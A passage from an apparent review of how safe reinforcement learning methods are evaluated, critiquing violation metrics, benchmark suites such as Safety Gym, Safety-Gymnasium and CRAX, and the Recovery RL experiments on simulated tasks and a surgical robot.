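With 500 test episodes, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on the last two tasks. On CarGoal1, the new method violated the constraint about twice as often as Recovery RL, so some of its higher return may come from taking more risk. On DoggoGoal1, the two returns were almost identical, at about 7, and the methods differed mainly in safety.

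Methods matched on final safety can also differ in how many violations they commit during training. On DoggoGoal1, the new method was much safer at the end but had more violations during training, 706 against 546. The paper is inconsistent about which it matched, referring to final safety in the text but to safety in training in the caption to the training curves. Readers therefore have to check the violation figures before treating the comparison of returns as fair. Even a perfect match covers only one level of safety, and the methods' ranking could change at a stricter one.

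*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead groups its CartPole results by return and compares safety within each group. In CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and one of the paper's safety measures is the share of episodes in which the pole tilts more than 9 degrees. In the group with returns near 500, the proposed method had the lowest share in almost every comparison. Grouping by return separates safe behaviour from inactivity, since an agent that does nothing falls into a low-return group. But it doesn't show how often each method reached a given group, or how many violations the method had before reaching it.

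### The success-to-violation ratio

Thananjeyan and colleagues wanted a single number for how efficiently a method trades violations for successes. After each episode, they compute

score = (S + 1) / (V + 1)

where S is cumulative task successes and V is cumulative violations. Higher is better, and the added ones prevent division by zero. They prefer this to reward per episode because their episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds or breaks a constraint. They also tuned every method to maximise the score.

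| Successes | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 501 |
| 500 | 1 | 250.5 |
| 500 | 4 | 100.2 |
| 500 | 99 | 5.01 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.96 |
| 250 | 0 | 251 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.50 |

The score is most sensitive near zero violations. The first violation always halves it, while the hundredth lowers it by only 1%. A run with 250 successes and no violations narrowly beats one with 500 successes and a single violation. That ranking may be right for a surgical robot, but it is hard to defend when a violation means knocking over a block. An agent that does nothing scores higher, at 1, than an agent with 50 successes and 100 violations.

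The size of the first drop comes from the added 1, which was only there to avoid dividing by zero. Adding 10 to both counts instead would give a run with 500 successes a score of 51 with no violations and 46.4 with one, a drop of 9% instead of 50%. The choice of constant hardly matters when a run has hundreds of violations.

The score rises slowly with each success and drops suddenly with each violation, so its curve over training has a sawtooth shape. If successes and violations both accumulate at steady rates, the score settles near the ratio of the two rates. In a run without violations, however, the score keeps growing with the number of successes, so doubling the length of the run roughly doubles the score, even if the agent has learned nothing new. Scores from runs of different lengths are therefore not comparable when violations are rare.

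Thananjeyan and colleagues compute the score for each of ten seeds and report the mean. Suppose a method has two seeds with 500 successes each, one with no violations and the other with nine. The scores are 501 and 50.1, so the mean is about 276. Averaging the counts first gives 500 successes and 4.5 violations, and a score of 501/5.5, or about 91, which is about a third of the mean score.

The mean is higher because the violation-free seed contributes 91% of the sum. A second method with 500 successes per seed, but four violations in one seed and five in the other, would score 100.2 and 83.5, with a mean of about 92. The first method's mean ratio is three times as high, although both methods have the same number of successes and the same nine violations in total. The mean ratio is therefore higher for a method whose violations are concentrated in a few seeds, and such a method is arguably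 riskier to use on a single robot.

A high ratio shows that a method had many successes for each violation, but not how many of either it had. A method that scores twice as high as another may have twice the successes, half the violations or, when violations are near zero, just one violation fewer. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL is 2 to 20 times more efficient than the next best method. The ratio alone doesn't show which of these differences produced that advantage, but their supplement gives the separate counts.

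*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar ratio of reward to cost, and its table for the trained task policies also lists reward and cost separately. Adding a safety-related reward raised the ratio by greatly reducing violations, but it also slightly reduced task reward, which the ratio alone would not have shown.

Dividing return by cost also works only when returns are positive. In Recovery RL's navigation tasks, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, so returns are negative. A return of −100 divided by a cost of 1 is −100, while the same return divided by a cost of 10 is −10, so the less safe agent would have the higher ratio. Using the number of successes instead of the return avoids this problem.

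### Reward curves that leave out violating episodes

The supplement to the Recovery RL paper also has curves of reward per episode, smoothed over 100 episodes in simulation. Thananjeyan and colleagues left out every episode that ended in a violation because they thought including these episodes would bias the curves against algorithms that violate constraints often. They say the remaining episodes give a good measure of the quality of each algorithm's solutions.

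The curves therefore show reward only for episodes without a violation, which can favour an agent that violates the constraint often. Suppose one agent violates it in 80% of episodes and averages a reward of 90 in the rest, while another violates it in 5% and averages 70 in the rest. The curves show 90 for the first agent and 70 for the second. If violating episodes count as zero reward, the averages over all episodes are 18 and 66.5.

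The methods are also compared on different episodes. If some starting positions are harder than others, an agent that crashes from all the hard ones is judged only on the easy ones. Gaps in the plots indicate poor safety rather than missing data. In the physical robot experiment, which had two starting positions, the unconstrained algorithm is missing from the reward plot because it never made progress from the harder one. Some other plots have a single line because only one of three runs satisfied the constraint.

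Including the violating episodes wouldn't necessarily have been better. In Object Extraction, the reward is −1 per step until the robot lifts the block, so a robot that topples a block after five steps scores about −5, while one that succeeds after 20 steps scores about −20. Counting the violating episodes here would make frequent violators look better, the opposite of the bias that Thananjeyan and colleagues wanted to prevent. This is a stronger reason for leaving those episodes out than the one they gave.

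*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps every episode but counts only the reward collected before the first violation, and it also reports the probability that an episode contains a violation. In Recovery RL, where the first violation ends the episode, this reward measure would be nearly the same as ordinary reward per episode and would have the same problem with negative rewards. Curves that omit episodes with violations are still useful for judging how well an agent does the task when it stays safe, as long as the share of omitted episodes is also reported.

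### Falls-to-success

Daneshmand and colleagues count how many times a robot falls before it has learned its task. Falls-to-success is the number of training falls before an agent first reaches, and holds, a set level of reward. They compute it for each seed as follows:

1. Smooth the reward curve by averaging each point with the points just before it, over a window of about 5% of the run.
2. Find the first point where the smoothed reward reaches the threshold and stays at or above it for a full window.
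3. Read off the cumulative number of falls at that point.

The requirement to stay above the threshold prevents one lucky evaluation from counting as success. On Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary PPO succeeds on five of ten seeds under this rule but would succeed on all ten if a single crossing were enough.

The result also depends on the reward threshold. Daneshmand and colleagues use one main threshold per robot and report results at seven, spread around it. For HalfCheetah, they took the main threshold of 4,800 from the standard version of the task, in which the robot can't end an episode by falling. In their version it can, and no method's average final reward reached 4,800. Reporting only one threshold would have hidden a change in the ranking. PPO-Lagrangian reached the lowest threshold, 2,400, after about one fall, and their own method, SafeExplorer, reached it after eight.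 At higher thresholds, SafeExplorer did better.

If a seed has fallen 300 times by the end of training without reaching the threshold, its falls-to-success is censored, meaning we know only that it is at least 300. Daneshmand and colleagues report how many seeds succeeded and average falls-to-success over those seeds. They use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. They also give a lower bound that includes the censored seeds.

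They considered scoring each unsuccessful seed by its total number of falls, but rejected this because an agent that never falls and never learns would look like the safest. In one of their own tests, on another simulated four-legged robot called Ant, they restricted the task policy to a small, fixed safe region. The robot fell only four times on average, but its reward stayed near 990, far below the threshold of 2,250. With standard SafeExplorer, the robot fell 24 times before reaching the threshold, so the restricted version would have received the better score despite failing to learn the task.

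Censoring has its own selection effect, because the average covers only the seeds that succeeded. On HalfCheetah, just three of SafeExplorer's ten seeds reached the main threshold, so its average there covers only those three. Comparing methods requires both the number of successful seeds and the number of falls, because a method with few of each isn't clearly better than one with more of both.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) uses a related measure that counts environment steps instead of falls. It records how many steps the return curve takes to level off, and requires the policy at that point to satisfy the constraints. This shows how quickly a method finds a safe policy, but not how much it violates the constraints before then. The measure also sets no minimum return, so a curve that levels off early at a low return can still score well.

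Falls-to-success doesn't count falls after the robot reaches the threshold. On Ant, SafeExplorer had 24 falls before that point and an average of 866 over the whole run, so most came later. One possible reason is that the method gradually enlarges the region in which the task policy acts without help. Falls-to-success is the relevant measure if training stops at the threshold, but the total matters more if the robot keeps learning. Daneshmand and colleagues report the total separately, next to the final reward.

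## What do Safety Gym and later benchmarks record?

Different groups can compare their violation counts only if they train on the same tasks with the same costs. Before 2019, papers tended to use their own environments and scoring methods. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, states that the benchmark's purpose is to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. Later suites keep much of Safety Gym's design but focus more on the final policy.

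### Robots, tasks and costs in Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves in a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, so it needs both to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk as well as avoid things.

Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal it drives to a series of target areas, in Button it presses the lit button among several, and in Push it moves a box into a target area. The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the floor that it can drive through), vases (light objects it should not touch or move), pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons.

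Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many more. Levels 1 and 2 together make up 18 constrained environments. The level 1 versions of Goal and Push contain one vase and one pillar respectively, but hitting these objects doesn't count as a violation.

The simulator randomises the layout at the start of each episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. The agent has to find objects with a simulated lidar, a sensor that detects nearby objects of each kind. A safety critic trained here would have to recognise danger in layouts it has never seen.

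At each step, the environment reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element and one overall cost. Ray and colleagues use only the overall cost, which is either 0 or 1, in their experiments. Safety Gym has no built-in cost budget, so users choose their own. Ray and colleagues set a budget of d = 25 for episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, and many later papers also use 25. The Doggo robot trains for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the other two robots.

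### Scores relative to an unconstrained agent

Some environments are far more crowded than others, so raw costs are hard to average. This is why Ray and colleagues score each agent relative to unconstrained PPO, as the previous section described. The violation score compares only the final cost above the budget:

normalised violation = max(0, J − d) / (J_PPO − d)

Here J is the agent's final average episode cost and J_PPO is PPO's. If PPO ends at a cost of 65 and another agent at 45, their excesses over a budget of 25 are 40 and 20, and the second agent scores 0.5. PPO itself scores 1 on every measure. The other algorithms' averages over all 18 environments were:

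| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |

TRPO and PPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to the cost budget, with about a quarter of PPO's cost rate but also only about a quarter of PPO's return. CPO kept most of PPO's return, but its cost rate was also most of PPO's.

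A relative cost rate doesn't show whether training met the absolute target of 0.025 unsafe steps per step. If PPO's cost rate in some environment is 0.06, a relative score of 0.245 means a rate of about 0.015, which is below the target. If PPO's rate is 0.2, the same score means a rate of 0.049, about twice the target.

The violation score has the same weakness. CPO scored 0.757 on the level 1 environments and 0.428 on level 2, although level 2 has more obstacles. The score divides CPO's excess over the cost budget by PPO's excess, which is much larger at level 2, so a lower score there need not mean fewer unsafe steps. On the Doggo environments CPO scored 1.065, which means its final policies exceeded the budget by slightly more than those of PPO, which was trained without a budget.

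These baselines date from 2019, and Ray and colleagues did not present them as the best each algorithm could do. They tuned the settings by hand and ran three seeds per environment. Safety Gym also depends on a simulator interface whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to the benchmark.

### CPO's poor result

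In Safety Gym, CPO failed to meet the budget in virtually every environment, while the Lagrangian methods more or less met it. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which had favoured it over a Lagrangian method. Joshua Achiam was first author of the 2017 paper and co-wrote the Safety Gym paper with two others, so the new result did not come from a rival group running CPO carelessly. OpenAI described it as overturning a previous result in the field.

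Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO's updates, and infer that their Safety Gym environments are harder than those in earlier tests. But they also ran a simplified CPO, without the learned predictor of failures that the original experiments used to reshape the cost signal.

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a suite built on a different physics simulator, found that another possible cause is the random noise these algorithms add to their actions to explore during training. When Gronauer reduced the noise steadily to zero over the run, CPO usually met its cost limit, even without the failure predictor. By the scores in Gronauer's results table, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were each within the limit on 13 of 16 tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian still did better overall, beating all the other constrained methods on 10 tasks. Gronauer also chose the best settings for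 each task from a grid and switched the noise off entirely for the final test. CPO's final policies look better here than they did in 2019, but reducing noise late in a run does not prevent violations at the start.

Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the code matters as well. They compared three implementations of CPO on four navigation tasks, and CPO ended over the cost limit in all twelve cases, but by very different amounts. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, CPO's final cost was 1.10 times the limit in their implementation and about twice the limit in the other two. Their implementation was within the cost limit on all six tasks that had a speed limit instead of obstacles.

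Their larger comparison covers 20 navigation tasks. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each ended over the limit on 12 of them. PPO-Lagrangian did so on only six, partly because it achieved very little. On six of the 14 tasks where it stayed within the limit, its return was less than a tenth of PPO's. CPO therefore does seem to have trouble staying within the limit on navigation tasks, but these results only weakly support the claim that Lagrangian methods in general do better.

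### Records of training in the later suites

Bullet-Safety-Gym has four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged Ant) and four tasks. It can be used to study safety during training, but Gronauer's report puts that outside its scope. The report ignores earlier violations as long as the final policy satisfies the constraint, which is reasonable for a policy trained in simulation before it runs on a real robot. The main table gives final return relative to unconstrained TRPO and final cost divided by the limit, while cost during training appears only as curves.

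Even so, Gronauer reports that none of the five algorithms completed a training run without a violation. Gronauer suggests that on-policy methods of this kind may be unsuitable for learning on real robots, where the constraint must always hold.

Safety-Gymnasium, the direct successor to Safety Gym, keeps the three robots and adds others, along with tasks such as running under a speed limit. Its main tables also describe final policies, tested in ten evaluation rounds over several seeds. They divide cost by the limit, so a policy exactly at the limit scores 1, whereas it would score 0 in Safety Gym's violation column. A reader comparing the two sets of tables could easily mistake a compliant policy for one that exceeds its limit.

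Ji and colleagues do include a bar chart of training, which sorts episode costs into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian had a larger share of episodes than CPO in both extreme bands, because its cost swung further above and below the limit. CPPO-PID, a variant with a steadier rule for adjusting the penalty, spent less time in the strongly unsafe band. The chart shows swings like these, which cost rate misses. But it gives shares instead of totals, and it doesn't show whether the unsafe episodes came early or late.

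OmniSafe is a large library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms from the same group at Peking University. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* page reports benchmark results as means and standard deviations from ten evaluation rounds per algorithm. Its *Case Study* is more useful here because it plots the distribution of all episode costs over training runs of 10 million steps, with five seeds. The documentation describes safe learning, and not just a safe result, as one of the main reasons the field exists. It recommends looking at the largest violation in a run as well as how often cost stays below the limit.

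The plots leave out every data point more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the largest violation shown may not be the largest in the run. With 1,000-step episodes, five runs of 10 million steps contain 50,000 episodes, and a filter that removed 0.5% of them would hide 250. For a robot that can break, those 250 episodes may matter more than all the others.

*Benchmarks*, in the documentation of the FSRL library, plots reward and cost curves for tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, averaged over three seeds at default settings. The curves show roughly when cost was high, but a reader would have to estimate the area under each cost curve to get the number of violations.

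### Overshoot during training in CRAX

CRAX, the 2026 benchmark that is the source of the overshoot measure CumViol, records training more deliberately. It runs the simulation on a graphics processor, which makes runs of 500 million steps practical. Tomilin and colleagues calculated overshoot for four of their seven safe methods on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks.

The clearest gap between training and final policy was on Humanoid Velocity, the speed-limit task described earlier, where all four methods ended within budget but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it on the way:

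| Method | Final return | Final cost | Over budget during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than the whole budget on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods that stayed within budget throughout, but its return was less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's. Its agent hardly walked, and Tomilin and colleagues say that the method barely learned the task.

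The result also doesn't extend to every method in the benchmark. CRPO and PPOSauté are missing from the overshoot analysis, and they ended over budget on this task, at 29.0 and 480.5 respectively, compared with 1,153 for unconstrained PPO.

Across the eight tasks, faster learning tended to come with more overshoot. P3O, which raises its cost penalty step by step while the agent is over budget, had the highest average reward efficiency of the four, at 0.59. It also overshot the most on every task except Point Circle, where a robot drives in circles inside a boundary. PPO-PID adjusts its penalty more responsively than PPO-Lagrangian, and overshot less on every task where either overshot. Their final scores are close, so a table of final policies would show little of this difference.

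On Point Circle and Point Push, all four methods overshot noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Recovery RL was designed to avoid this problem by training the safety critic on recorded violations before the task begins. CRAX would be a good place to test whether that works, but its baselines don't include a recovery method.

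### Why these suites are a poor test of recovery methods

Most of the suites' standard budgets allow some unsafe behaviour, while a recovery policy is supposed to prevent every violation, so a direct comparison between Lagrangian and recovery agents can be unfair to either. A Lagrangian agent with a budget of 25 is allowed to use all of it to earn more reward, and shouldn't be criticised for doing so. A recovery agent that gives up reward to reach a cost of 2 gets no credit in a table that only records whether the final cost is below 25. Safety Gym's cost rate favours the safer agent, but CRAX's overshoot measure does not, as Run A showed.

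In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the broader objection that no positive budget is acceptable if a violation is a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero on level 2 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and measured the share of episodes with no violations.

Wagner and colleagues' results show that a policy can meet an average cost budget and still violate constraints in many episodes. On the Goal task with the Point robot, their own method ended with an average cost of 18, which would meet a budget of 25, but only 68% of its episodes were free of violations. If each unsafe step cost 1, the other 32% averaged about 56 unsafe steps per episode (18 / 0.32 ≈ 56). CPO had no violations in 86% of its episodes, but its return was negative. None of the methods was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues evaluate only the learned policy and exclude safe exploration from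 their scope, so even this stricter test does not measure violations during training.

The Gather tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym have a much tighter budget. A robot collects apples and avoids bombs, and the cost limit is 0.2 per episode. If touching a bomb adds 1 to the cost, a policy that meets the limit has at most a 20% chance of touching any bomb in an episode. Two of TRPO-Lagrangian's three failures in the suite were on Gather tasks, and Gronauer notes that it was weaker there, where costs are rare. CPO met the limit on all four Gather tasks. Recovery methods are meant for rare, serious events, so tasks like these would suit them better than a crowded floor with a budget of 25.

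A further problem is that Safety Gym episodes continue after a violation. A robot that drives into a hazard incurs a cost of 1 at every step until it leaves, so a good safety layer should also get the robot out. Recovery RL's critic can't guide it out, because the critic's training target in any unsafe state is 1, whatever the robot does next. Driving out of the hazard and driving further in get the same score, which gives a recovery policy that picks the lowest-scoring action no basis for choosing between them.

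Researchers can fix this by ending each episode at the first violation, or by changing the critic so that it values leaving the hazard. Ending the episode changes the benchmark, so the results are no longer comparable with the published cost rates. Changing the critic makes the tested method no longer quite Recovery RL. Zhang and colleagues compared two recovery methods on Safety Gym tasks and reported the share of test episodes with a violation, which isn't comparable with the 2019 scores either.

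In CRAX, costs are harder to interpret as counts of unsafe events. In Humanoid Height, for example, the cost grows with how far the robot rises above a height limit, so a cost of 25 doesn't mean 25 unsafe steps. Falling ends the episode for most of the walking robots, but it adds to the cost only in the Pathway task. A recovery method that prevented falls, like Daneshmand and colleagues' SafeExplorer, would not directly lower the cost on Humanoid Velocity by doing so. It might even raise the cost, because a robot that stays upright has more time to break the speed limit.

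Finally, the suites include hardly any recovery methods. Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms, Gronauer tested five, and Safety-Gymnasium's results tables cover 13, but none of these has a recovery policy. CRAX's baselines in 2026 don't have one either. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists 33 algorithms, including model-based and offline ones, and none switches to a separate recovery policy. The "recovery" step that some papers describe in CPO is a training update that lowers the single policy's constraint cost, and it doesn't take over from the task policy during an episode.

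The choice of baselines matters because most are on-policy and discard their experience after each update. Ray and colleagues warned in 2019 that methods without a memory of past experience are fundamentally limited in how safely they can train, since they must keep encountering danger to keep learning about it. They considered memory-based and model-based methods more promising. Recovery RL is memory-based in this sense, because it stores past violations and keeps learning from them. If a recovery method had fewer training violations than the suites' usual baselines, the reason might be this memory rather than the recovery policy. To separate the two effects, researchers would need an off-policy Lagrangian baseline with the same stored violations, which is close to the comparison that Thananjeyan and colleagues set up on their own tasks.

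## What did the original Recovery RL experiment find?

The best-known evidence that a recovery policy reduces violations during training comes from a 2020 experiment by Thananjeyan and colleagues, whose paper has 210 citations in Scopus. They reported that Recovery RL traded off task successes against constraint violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and three times more efficiently on a surgical robot.

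### Tasks and competing methods

The experiment used six simulated tasks and one physical task:

| Task | Goal | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 and Navigation 2 | Move a point about 50 units to a goal | Hitting an obstacle or the edge of the workspace |
| Maze | Get from the left corridor to a target in the right one | Hitting a wall |
| Image Maze | Cross a shorter maze, using only images | Hitting a wall |
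| Object Extraction | Grasp and lift a red block from among other blocks | Tilting any block by 15 degrees or more |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | The same, while another arm moves in and out of the workspace | Tilting a block or hitting the other arm |
| Image Obstacle Avoidance (physical) | Bring the tip of a robot arm within 2 mm of a target, using only camera images | Touching a 3D-printed obstacle |

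The physical robot was the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms and fairly imprecise movements. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to detect collisions from the robot's motor currents and joint positions, so the violation count on hardware is only as accurate as that network.

A violation ends the episode, so it can lower the success-to-violation ratio both by adding a violation and by preventing a success. Suppose all 1,000 episodes of a run end in either a success or a violation. Cutting violations from 200 to 100 raises successes from 800 to 900, and the ratio rises from about 4.0 to 8.9.

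The researchers compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignores constraints and with five safe methods:

- **Lagrangian relaxation (LR)** penalises the policy when the safety critic's score exceeds the risk threshold, and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training.
- **SQRL**, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, adds a filter to LR. It keeps drawing actions from the policy until one scores at or below the threshold.
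- **RSPO** is LR with a penalty weight that falls to zero on a fixed schedule.
- **Reward penalty (RP)** subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation.
- **RCPO** subtracts the safety critic's score from the reward, with an adjustable weight.

All of them, including Recovery RL's task policy, learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. All except RP and the unconstrained agent also had the same safety critic, pretrained on the same recorded violations. The pretrained critic alone therefore can't explain Recovery RL's lead over LR, SQRL, RSPO and RCPO.

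SQRL is the most informative comparison because, like Recovery RL, it blocks actions that the critic scores above the threshold. SQRL can only replace them with other actions its own policy might take, which may all be dangerous near an obstacle. Recovery RL instead takes the replacement from a separate policy trained only to reduce risk.

The researchers ran each method ten times in simulation and three times on the physical robot. On the robot, they compared Recovery RL only with LR and the unconstrained agent. They left out RP, which they had included in the simulations because it was simple and surprisingly effective.

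### What was 2 to 20 times better

The headline figures compare ratios of successes to violations, so they don't mean that Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times fewer violations. The next best method can also differ from task to task, and on the physical robot it was the better of only two alternatives.

The researchers' explanation of the result supports the claim about violations. They found that the competing methods often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL, but with many more violations. In those cases, most of the difference in the ratio comes from violations.

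The reported figures changed between versions of the paper. In an early preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported that Recovery RL was 2 to 80 times better in simulation and 12 times better on hardware, with three runs per method. The hardware figure came from a task that was easier to reset, in which the arm had to reach a target without crossing an invisible stay-out zone. A later version replaced this task with the one using the physical obstacles, and there Recovery RL was three times better.

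The upper figure for simulation fell from 80 to 20 in the version with ten runs. The extra runs may not be the only reason, since the researchers also raised the risk threshold on Navigation 2 from 0.1 to 0.2. Thananjeyan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), gives the later figures of 2 to 20 and 3, but the project website of Thananjeyan and colleagues still has the old ones.

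### Successes and violations plotted separately

The clearest result is on Object Extraction, for which Thananjeyan plots successes and violations separately. Recovery RL with model-based recovery had both the most successes and the fewest violations, so it ranks first however the two are weighted. On the physical robot, Recovery RL was generally both safer and more successful than the two methods it was compared with.

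The results on the other tasks are less clear-cut. In their supplement, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe Recovery RL as among the safest methods on every task, which is a weaker claim than that it was always the safest. When another method had fewer violations or more successes than Recovery RL, it did worse on the other measure. Safety Gym's dominance rule would leave such pairs unranked, but the ratio ranks them.

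The trade-off is largest on the dynamic-obstacle version of Object Extraction. This was the only task where Recovery RL's success rate was not at least comparable to the next best method's. It was also the only one where Recovery RL did not reach good solutions faster, as measured by reward in episodes without violations.

The ratio can hide this. If, hypothetically, one method has 600 successes and 100 violations, and another has 300 successes and 20 violations, the second has a ratio 2.4 times as high despite completing the task half as often. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if hitting the other arm would wreck the robot. But the higher ratio is weaker evidence for the recovery mechanism than the result on ordinary Object Extraction, because the second method may just be more cautious.

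### Model-free and model-based recovery

On the navigation tasks and both mazes, the model-based and model-free versions of the recovery policy both clearly outperformed the earlier methods. On the two Object Extraction tasks, only the model-based version did, and the model-free version did not perform nearly as well.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that model-based recovery compensates better for errors in the safety critic. On these tasks, it plans 15 steps ahead by drawing 400 candidate action sequences, keeping the 40 with the lowest predicted risk, and repeating the search five times. Each sequence includes many scores from the critic, so one wrong score has a limited effect, whereas the model-free policy relies on the score for a single action.

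The two versions also differed in when they took over. After tuning, the researchers used these settings:

| | Risk discount γ | Risk threshold | Earliest switch before a certain violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction, model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps |
| Object Extraction, model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Dynamic Obstacle, model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Dynamic Obstacle, model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |

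The last column uses the same calculation as the Navigation 1 example and assumes an accurate critic. On both tasks, the model-based version could therefore take control two steps earlier than the model-free version. An earlier switch might not have helped the model-free version, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from planning rather than the extra time.

The physical experiment used only the model-free version, so it doesn't test whether the planner that did best in simulated manipulation also works on a real robot.

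### Removing parts of the method

The researchers also tested Recovery RL on Object Extraction with individual parts switched off. It did much worse without pretraining for the critic and the recovery policy. Performance fell far less when both were pretrained but stopped learning once the task began. On this task, the agent therefore got most of the information it needed about danger from the recorded violations used in pretraining, rather than from experience during the task.

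The main experiment supplied 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 and got significantly worse only below that. Thananjeyan nonetheless describes the need for unsafe examples as a basic difficulty, because the more violations an agent must commit to learn about danger, the less it has protected itself. The recordings also had to come from the environment in which the agent would later learn, which Thananjeyan points out may be impractical where violations are very damaging.

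Switching off action relabelling lowered the ratio in a different way, because the agent then had few successes.

Videos from the Maze task show the intended effect of relabelling. According to Thananjeyan and colleagues, the task policy at first tries to go straight through the walls and the recovery policy keeps sending it back, so the agent bounces to and fro. Later the agent reaches the goal with occasional help. By the end of training, the task policy has learned a route around the walls, although its only training signal is reward, and the recovery policy rarely has to act.

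These tests cover a single task, in which nothing moves except the robot and whatever it touches. Freezing the critic and recovery policy caused only a small loss in this task, but the loss might be larger in the dynamic-obstacle task, where the danger also depends on another arm.

### Which part failed when a violation happened

To find out whether the critic or the recovery policy was at fault, Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active. The table gives their final figures alongside those from the earlier version with three runs per method:

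| Task | Model-free, final | Model-based, final | Model-free, earlier | Model-based, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Dynamic Obstacle | 55% | 27% | 94% | 83% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% | 19% | 17% |
| Image Obstacle Avoidance (physical) | 0% | not run | 0% | not run |

The two Navigation tasks are missing here because they had almost no violations, and the paper's final table and its caption disagree about them.

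On Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already active in 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger before the block tipped over. The critic may still have contributed to these violations. If it detects danger too late to prevent a violation, the violation counts as a failure of the recovery policy. The recovery policy also uses the critic's scores to choose its actions, so it will fail too if the critic detects danger but doesn't identify the least dangerous action.

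A high percentage also doesn't mean that recovery usually fails. Suppose 49 of 50 violations happened while the recovery policy was active. If there were 5,000 recovery attempts, about 1% failed, and if there were 100, about half failed. The breakdown covers only the violations, so it doesn't show how many attempts there were.

On the physical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, which it was because the critic had scored its action at or below the threshold of 0.05. With the discount of 0.55 used there, an action certain to cause a collision on the next step should score 0.55, so a score of 0.05 would be right only if the chance of an immediate collision was about 9% or less. Some of the collisions may have been unlikely accidents, since the robot moves imprecisely, but the researchers conclude that the quality of the critic was the bottleneck. A better recovery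 policy would not have prevented these collisions, because the robot never switched to it.

This is compatible with Recovery RL's threefold advantage on the same robot, because the breakdown leaves out every time the recovery policy took over and kept the arm clear of the obstacles. In these three runs, the arm never hit an obstacle while the recovery policy was in control.

The dynamic-obstacle task had both kinds of failure. With model-based recovery, 73% of violations happened while the recovery policy was inactive. The pretraining data may be one reason. Thananjeyan explains that the researchers recorded violations for both extraction tasks by guiding the gripper towards the red block and adding random noise to its movements once it was close enough to topple something. This would produce many toppled blocks but perhaps few collisions with the other arm, so the critic may have had little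 chance to learn about collisions.

The diagnosis for some tasks also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, Thananjeyan and colleagues blamed the critic for most violations on Image Maze, because the recovery policy was active in fewer than a fifth of them. In the final version it was active in more than half, which suggests that the recovery policy was mostly at fault instead. The corresponding share for dynamic obstacles fell. The results for Maze and Object Extraction changed much less, so they are a safer basis for conclusions about what caused the violations.

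The researchers see the high percentages as encouraging. They suggest that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic's alarm could be used to call in a human supervisor instead. That might work for Object Extraction, if the alarm leaves a person enough time to react. On the physical robot, the supervisor would have had no warning before any of the collisions.

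## Do recovery methods keep their lead when other groups test them?

Thananjeyan and colleagues designed Recovery RL, chose the tasks and set up the competing methods, so their results need confirmation from other groups. Four later papers from other universities tested Recovery RL, a rebuilt version of it or a closely related method. Each proposes a new method, which gives its authors a reason to want the older one to do worse. They have less at stake when they compare Recovery RL with a third method, such as an agent without a safety layer, so those comparisons deserve the most weight.

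### How SafeExplorer works

Daneshmand and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their method, SafeExplorer, adapts PPO to robots that already have a recovery controller. The recovery policy takes over from the task policy whenever the robot's height and tilt are too far from its normal upright pose, and it hands back control once the robot is close enough again. The permitted distance starts near zero and grows steadily during training, so the recovery policy corrects almost every wobble at first and the task policy gets more freedom later.

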